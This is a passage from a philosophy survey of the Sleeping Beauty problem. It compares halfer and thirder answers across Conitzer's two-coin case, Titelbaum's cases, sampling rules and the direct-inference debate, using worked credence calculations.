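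| Values of the signal (*N*) | Credence in a match, two-coin case | Credence in Heads, original puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 2/5 = 0.400 |
| 10 | 19/39 ≈ 0.487 | 10/29 ≈ 0.345 |
| 100 | 199/399 ≈ 0.499 | 100/299 ≈ 0.334 |

The details that raise the two-coin answer to 1/2 also lower the answer in the original puzzle to 1/3, so a halfer who accepts this repair becomes a thirder. Neal answers 1/3 in the original puzzle. To keep the answer of 1/2 in that puzzle, a halfer must insist that the wakings are exactly alike. If the wakings in the two-coin case are also exactly alike, apart from the face of the coin, the rule again gives 1/3 in that case.

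*The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) had already used such a detail against halfers. In its Technicolor Beauty case, a friend rolls a die and, depending on the result, shows Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she wakes and sees red, the rule eliminates the world in which the coin landed Heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely worlds remain, one of them with Heads, so her credence in Heads is exactly 1/3. Because the colours always differ, two of them have the same effect as an unlimited number of random signals. Adding the papers to the two-coin case likewise gives a credence of exactly 1/2 in a match.

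Titelbaum argues that the answer must also be 1/3 without the papers. Just before Beauty looks, she knows that she will see either red or blue, and that 1/3 is right in both cases. She should therefore already have a credence of 1/3, and at that moment she knows no more about the coin than she would in the original puzzle. Titelbaum acknowledges that followers of the Halfer Rule can reject the principles behind this argument, but he considers the gap between the rule's two answers a serious objection to it.

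*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* responds to a similar worry about a Beauty who is a computer program whose only experience after waking is a string of random bits. Her credence in Heads is 1/2 before the first bit and 2/5 after it, whether the bit is 0 or 1. According to the post, she need not adopt 2/5 in advance, because "a 0 arrives first on some day" and "a 1 arrives first on some day" can both be true after Tails. This explains where the 2/5 comes from, but the same overlap produces 1/3 in Conitzer's case. A reader objects in the comments that Beauty still receives only one bit at each waking, and that this bit is unrelated to the coin.

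The same reader objects to the sharp line between identical and nearly identical experiences. Suppose Beauty sees a dot at the centre of her vision on Monday and, if she wakes on Tuesday, a dot too slightly off centre for her ever to notice. It is hard to believe that her credence in Heads should depend on whether these count as the same experience.

This sharp line also weakens Halpern's example. In it, the coin is biased, Beauty wakes thousands of times after Tails, and the rule keeps her almost certain of Heads. But if she also sees a random number between one and a million at each waking, the rule gives her a credence of about 0.99 in Tails, whatever the number is. Meacham's argument about brains in vats is limited in the same way, because it covers only brains whose experiences are exactly like yours.

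### Harder cases for those who accept 1/3

Button and colleagues allow that a halfer can accept the unwelcome result in Conitzer's example by insisting that the extra information changes the case enough to change the answer. They think their own example blocks this reply.

In its simplest version, Beauty wakes on both days, and the researchers toss each of two numbered coins twice. If a coin's first toss lands Heads, its number appears on a screen on one of the two days, and the second toss determines which. If the first toss lands Tails, the number never appears. On one of the days, Beauty sees that the number 1 isn't on the screen. What should her credence be that coin 1's first toss landed Heads?

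If she sees neither number, the Halfer Rule eliminates only the worlds in which the two numbers appear on different days. The remaining worlds have a total probability of 14/16, and those in which coin 1 first landed Heads have a total probability of 6/16, so the rule gives Heads a probability of 3/7. If she sees only the number 2, the probability is 1/3. With no second coin, it would have been 1/2. The coins are independent, so Button and colleagues find it absurd that news about coin 2 should affect this probability at all, and more absurd that it should do so by different amounts.

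They also describe a version with 40,000 coins. About 10,000 numbers appear each day, and of the roughly 30,000 coins whose numbers don't appear, about a third first landed Heads. If the researchers picked the coin in question at random, 1/3 is clearly the right answer, and the rule gives that answer. The halfer has to explain why the answer should be different when there are fewer unrelated coins.

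The halfer has an explanation. If Beauty sees neither number, the other day may look the same, because both coins may have landed Tails first. If she sees the number 2, the other day must look different, since each number appears at most once. No world then contains two wakings that fit her evidence, so the halfer and the thirder both get 1/3. Anyone who already accepts that details matter when they distinguish one waking from another should expect these results. The example makes the rule's problem more obvious, but it probably doesn't add a new kind of problem.

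Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, raise the opposite objection, that the rule gives no weight to some evidence that seems relevant. Their case, adapted from Ruth Weintraub, involves three people and a fair coin. If the coin lands Heads, one person sees a red light and two see green. If it lands Tails, two see red and one sees green. You see red, which seems to favour Tails by two to one. But someone sees red either way, so under the rule your credence in Tails stays at 1/2. Here too, a fuller description of the evidence would help. If each person also sees a random number from a large range, your credence in Tails under the rule rises to nearly 2/3, again the thirder's answer.

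Their other example involves no unusual memory loss. Either one person is in a black room or two people are in separate black rooms, with equal probability. Each person tosses a coin. Under the rule, your credence that you are the only person is 1/2 before you toss and 2/5 afterwards, however your coin lands. Isaacs and colleagues say that the rule has few defenders in physics or philosophy, but that every precise theory they know of faces very serious objections.

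Meacham defends the rule with a comparison of this kind. Button and colleagues list him among those who raised the problem of irrelevant information, which he did in 2008, seven years before Conitzer's paper. His judgement that the rule fares no worse than its rivals depends on how much weight one gives to its good results with exact duplicates, since a small difference between the duplicates removes those results.

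## Can a halfer give up the rule and still answer one half?

A halfer who does not accept 1/3 in the two-coin case may drop the Halfer Rule and look for another general method that still gives 1/2 in the original puzzle. Conitzer explores this option with a second version of the example.

### Waking Beauty only on Heads days

The set-up is the same as in the two-coin case, except that the researchers wake Beauty only on days whose coin landed Heads. She knows this beforehand.

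| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Awake | Awake | Asleep | Asleep |
| Tuesday | Awake | Asleep | Awake | Asleep |

When Beauty wakes, she can infer that today's coin landed Heads, so showing it to her makes no difference. What should her credence be that the coins match?

Conitzer thinks any reasonable halfer must answer 1/3. TT is impossible, because Beauty would have slept through both days. HT and TH differ only in which day she wakes, so they deserve equal credence. The only reason to favour HH over either of them is that it contains two wakings instead of one. A halfer can't use that reason, because it would also favour Tails in the original puzzle. HH, HT and TH therefore get 1/3 each.

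In this variant, waking at all is evidence against a match, just as a friend's "yes" is when you ask whether at least one of two coins landed Heads.

In both this case and the two-coin case, Beauty is awake, knows that today's coin landed Heads, and knows that both coins are fair. The cases differ only in what the researchers do on Tails days, and she knows that today isn't one. If that difference is irrelevant, a halfer who answers 1/3 here must also answer 1/3 in the two-coin case. To avoid this, the halfer has to say that what would have happened on a Tails day changes the right credence on a Heads day.

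The thirder avoids this problem because the same four Heads wakings occur in both cases, two of them in HH, so the thirder answers 1/2 each time. Still, the halfer's claim isn't absurd, since when a friend reports on two coins, the right credence also depends on what the friend would have said if the coins had landed differently.

### Sampling from the wakings

Conitzer offers the halfer a rule under which Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world, then applies Bayes' rule. To do this, she multiplies each world's prior probability by the fraction of its wakings that fit her evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

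In the two-coin case, every world contains two wakings. If Beauty sees Heads, her evidence fits both wakings in HH, half of them in HT and TH, and none in TT. Her credence in HH, and so in a match, is

(1 × 1/4) / [(1 × 1/4) + (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/2 × 1/4)] = 1/2.

In the heads-only variant, HT and TH contain one waking each, and it is a Heads waking. The fraction is now 1 in all three surviving worlds, so her credence in a match is

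(1 × 1/4) / [(1 × 1/4) + (1 × 1/4) + (1 × 1/4)] = 1/3.

The rule also gives the halfer's answer of one half in the original puzzle. All the wakings there are alike, so the fraction is 1 in both the Heads world and the Tails world, and the two worlds remain equally probable.

| | Match, two-coin case | Match, heads-only variant | Heads, original puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer Rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
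| Random-sampling rule | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Thirder's count | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Both alternatives to the Halfer Rule have counterparts in anthropic reasoning, which studies what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. With wakings in place of observers, this is the random-sampling rule. The self-indication assumption weights each possibility by the number of observers it contains. Adding it to the sampling rule produces the thirder's count, because multiplying the number of wakings in a world by the fraction that fit Beauty's evidence gives the number that fit.

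To apply the sampling rule, a halfer must decide which wakings to include in the draw. Conitzer's calculations include only those in the experiment. Suppose Beauty also includes Sunday, before she goes to sleep, and Wednesday, after the experiment. Then one of her three wakings is in the experiment if the coin landed Heads, and two of her four are if it landed Tails, so in the original puzzle her credence in Heads is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. If she includes every day of a long life, her credence falls almost to 1/3. A halfer therefore has to justify leaving the other days out, and needs a better reason than that including them gives the wrong answer.

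### The price of sampling

A follower of the sampling rule becomes a Lewisian halfer. In the original puzzle, when Beauty learns that it is Monday, her evidence fits the only waking in the Heads world and one of the two in the Tails world. Her credence in Heads is therefore (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. She then faces the same foreseeable change in credence and the same sure loss as under Lewis's answer.

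The same problem occurs in the heads-only variant. Suppose Beauty wakes and hears that it is Monday. Coin one must then have landed Heads, which leaves HH and HT. Half of the wakings in HH are on Monday, as is the only waking in HT, so the sampling rule gives HH a credence of 1/3. Beauty is therefore twice as confident in Tails as in Heads for coin two, even though it is a separate fair coin, and she would be even if the researchers had not yet tossed it.

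This peculiarity does protect the sampling rule from one argument that Button and colleagues make against all halfers. If a first coin lands Tails, the researchers wake Beauty on both days. If it lands Heads, they wake her on only one day, determined by a second coin. If Beauty is a halfer, she wakes with credence 1/2 that the first coin landed Heads. If she then learns that it is Monday, she can rule out the world in which the first coin landed Heads and she is woken only on Tuesday. Button and colleagues conclude that her credence in Heads should now be (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. By symmetry, it should also be 1/3 if she learns that it is Tuesday, so it should have been 1/3 before she learned the day.

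The Halfer Rule gives 1/2 before Beauty learns the day and 1/3 afterwards, so this argument counts against it. The sampling rule gives 1/2 at both times, because only half of the wakings in the Tails world are on Monday. But in 400 runs of this experiment, the researchers would wake her on Monday about 300 times, and the first coin would have landed Heads in only about 100 of those runs. She has at most one Monday waking per run, so it is hard to see why her credence in Heads, once she knows it is Monday, should differ from that frequency of 1/3.

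Sampling can also make people disagree when they have the same evidence. Conitzer reports that John Pittard described such a case in 2015, and that the sampling rule gives the credences Pittard recommends in it. In a simple example of this disagreement, Beauty takes part in the original experiment, and Alex sleeps in the same room. The researchers wake Alex on just one day, which they choose with a second fair coin. Beauty and Alex find each other awake and talk.

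Alex was certain to find Beauty awake if her coin landed Tails, but had only an even chance if it landed Heads. Alex's credence in Heads is therefore 1/3. Beauty, who follows the sampling rule, reasons that Alex would be present at one of her two wakings after Tails, and had an even chance of being present at her only waking after Heads. She therefore considers the meeting equally likely either way, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. They can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty would eliminate the world in which her coin landed Heads and Alex woke on Tuesday, and would agree with Alex on 1/3. Conitzer notes that the Halfer Rule also avoids the disagreement in Pittard's case.

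Pittard accepts the disagreement because he thinks that in such situations the right credence can depend on whose perspective one occupies. Conitzer replies that someone could easily make money from the two participants. In the example with Alex, a bookmaker could pay Alex 1/3 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed Heads, then sell it to Beauty for 1/2 of a dollar. Beauty and Alex meet at most once per run, so she can't explain her price by the chance that the bet occurs twice. The coin also settles the bet the same way for both of them, so a neutral observer could say who had won.

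Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, adds an argument from dreams. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. In the dream, her credence in Heads should still be 1/2, and part of that is credence that the coin landed Heads and it is Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she rules out that possibility. If she then conditionalizes, as Lewisian halfers accept she should, her credence in Heads falls below 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if the four combinations of coin and day were equally likely in the dream. A halfer can reply that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but then has to explain why an uninformative dream should matter.

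Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends the Lewisian halfer, including the credence of 2/3 in Heads on learning that it is Monday. Schwarz grants that Beauty's evidence on waking, taken by itself, supports Heads to degree 1/3, but argues that she should also revise her Sunday beliefs in the way she expects to make her later beliefs most accurate. After Tails, she has the same belief on two days. Schwarz averages its accuracy over the two days, which leads to a credence of 1/2 in Heads, whereas adding the two scores would lead to 1/3.

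Ackermans objects that the result of Schwarz's averaging depends on what Beauty will remember on Wednesday. The result is 1/2 if the researchers erase her memory of Monday only after Tails, as in Schwarz's version of the experiment. It is 1/3 if they always erase her memory of Monday, as in Lewis's version, and 3/7 if they erase her memory of every waking, as in Elga's. Ackermans suggests averaging only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions. This restricts which moments count, much as the sampling rule has to leave out Sunday and Wednesday.

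### Titelbaum's two-toss case

In a 2012 example, Michael Titelbaum derives an awkward consequence from the halfer's answer to the original puzzle, using ordinary probability and no general rule for revising beliefs.

The researchers run the original experiment, but toss the coin on Monday after Beauty is back asleep. Titelbaum adds a second toss on Tuesday, which happens however the first lands and affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, not knowing the day, what should her credence be that today's toss will land Heads? Unlike in Conitzer's case, nobody shows her a coin, the toss is still to come, and the question is about a centered proposition.

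Today's toss lands Heads if it is Monday and Monday's toss lands Heads, or if it is Tuesday and Tuesday's toss lands Heads. A halfer has a credence of 1/2 that Monday's toss lands Heads. Since Beauty is awake, that outcome implies that today is Monday, so the first case also has a credence of 1/2. The second case is possible too, so the credence that today's toss lands Heads must be greater than 1/2.

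To get an exact figure, suppose that when one of Beauty's two waking days has Heads and the other has Tails, each day is equally likely to be today. This happens when Monday's toss lands Tails and Tuesday's lands Heads, which has probability 1/4, so the second way gets half of that, or 1/8.

| How today's toss lands Heads | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| It is Monday, and Monday's toss lands Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
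| It is Tuesday, and Tuesday's toss lands Heads | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Total | 5/8 | 1/2 |

In 400 runs there are about 600 wakings, and the day's toss lands Heads on 300 of them, or half. The halfer's figure is the average, over runs, of the proportion of Beauty's wakings that fall on a Heads day. In 200 runs she wakes only once, on a Heads day. In the other 200 she wakes twice, with one waking on a Heads day in 100 runs and neither in the other 100. The average is therefore (200 × 1 + 100 × 1/2)/400 = 5/8.

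Titelbaum finds a credence above 1/2 ridiculous. Even if the researchers handed Beauty the coin, told her it was fair and let her toss it herself, she would still think Heads more likely than Tails. Titelbaum directs the case at double halfers because they reject Lewis's 2/3 to avoid such attitudes to a future toss. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, the case shows that even double halfers can't match their credences to the objective chances for all propositions about coin tosses.

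### Do two direct inferences cancel out?

Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023), accepts Titelbaum's derivation but denies that it embarrasses halfers more than thirders. Pust's reply concerns direct inference, the practice of setting one's credence in an outcome equal to its known objective chance.

Direct inference needs a way to choose between chances when several apply. If 90 per cent of patients survive an operation but only 70 per cent of those over eighty do, you should use the 70 per cent figure for a patient of eighty-five, because it is more specific. But if you also learn that 95 per cent of patients who run marathons survive, and you know nothing about marathon runners over eighty in particular, direct inference doesn't tell you what to believe about a patient who belongs to both groups. Neither group is more specific than the other, so each statistic is inadmissible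 evidence for an inference from the other.

Pust finds a conflict of this kind in the two-toss case. Beauty knows that a fair toss on a day when she is awake has a 1/2 chance of landing Heads. Applied to today's toss, this gives 1/2. She also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- With a chance of 1/2, her only waking is on a day whose toss lands Heads.
- With a chance of 1/4, she wakes twice, and one of the two tosses lands Heads.
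- With a chance of 1/4, no toss on a day when she is awake lands Heads.

Applying these chances to her own experiment gives more than 1/2, and 5/8 if she divides the second possibility evenly. The inference to 1/2 uses a property of toss-experiment pairs, while the inference to 5/8 uses a property of experiments alone. Pust argues that a property of pairs can be neither more nor less specific than a property of single things, so neither inference takes precedence and each defeats the other. He claims only that the thirder has no undefeated direct inference to 1/2, not that 5/8 is correct. The reply doesn't help Lewis, because no chance in the original experiment supports 2/3 for a toss that Beauty knows is Monday's.

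Ackermans (2025) argues in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that only the inference about Monday's coin fails. The argument for more than 1/2 relies on giving Monday's toss a 1/2 credence of landing Heads, as halfers do. But Beauty also knows that she is awake today, so either Monday's toss lands Tails or it is Monday. Learning a statement of the form "Tails, or something else" raises the probability of Tails if one wasn't already certain of the statement. Her evidence is therefore inadmissible for an inference about Monday's coin, but it gives her no similar reason to doubt the inference about today's coin.

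To make sense of Beauty lacking this evidence, Ackermans again imagines her dreaming on either morning, unsure whether the researchers will wake her. Ackermans credits Pust with the objection that nobody can conditionalize on evidence about what is true today. She replies that the argument can compare what Beauty should believe with and without the evidence, so it doesn't require Beauty to revise her beliefs over time.

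A double halfer can resist that comparison too, because it depends on treating evidence about today as relevant to the coin even when that evidence rules out no possible world. Ackermans's answer therefore defends thirders better than it refutes double halfers. But it exposes a weakness in Pust's claim that both sides are equally badly off. Double halfers must rely on direct inference for Monday's toss but not for the coin in Beauty's hand, and Ackermans finds no independent argument for treating the two differently.

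### Applying Pust's reply to Conitzer's case

Pust does not discuss Conitzer, but a halfer might try the same strategy in the two-coin case. Suppose Beauty sees Heads. Among experiments in which she sees Heads at least once, the chance that the coins match is 1/3. But given any waking on which she sees Heads, the chance that the other day's coin also landed Heads is 1/2, and this chance applies to pairs of a toss and an experiment. If Pust is right about such pairs, the inferences from these two chances to Beauty's credence defeat each other, and Conitzer can't appeal to the coins' known chances to show that 1/2 is correct.

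The parallel with the two-toss case is weaker than it looks, because there Beauty knew on Sunday all the chances that lead to 5/8. Here the chance of a match in her experiment was 1/2 on Sunday, and she reaches 1/3 only by replacing "today's coin landed Heads" with the less informative "at least one coin landed Heads". If a theory of direct inference ignores this loss of information because one statement is about a pair and the other about an experiment, the theory may need correction. Pust notes that in 2011 Paul Thorn disputed an earlier, similar argument.

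Even if the strategy works, it only removes one argument for 1/2. It doesn't support 1/3, and it doesn't answer the Reflection objection, because a follower of the Halfer Rule still knows that her credence will rise to 1/2 when she hears the day. Pust doesn't settle how direct inference relates to other constraints on rational credence, and Reflection is one such constraint.

Double halfers face a similar change in the two-toss case. Before Beauty learns the day, her credence that today's toss will land Heads is 5/8, but she can foresee that it will fall to 1/2 whichever day she learns it is. A Lewisian halfer avoids this foreseeable fall. Her credence will be 2/3 if she learns it is Monday and 1/2 if she learns it is Tuesday, and these average to 5/8 when weighted by her credences of 3/4 and 1/4 in the two days. But on learning that it is Monday, she must then have a credence of 2/3 that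 a fair coin will land Heads, even though she knows the researchers have not yet tossed it.
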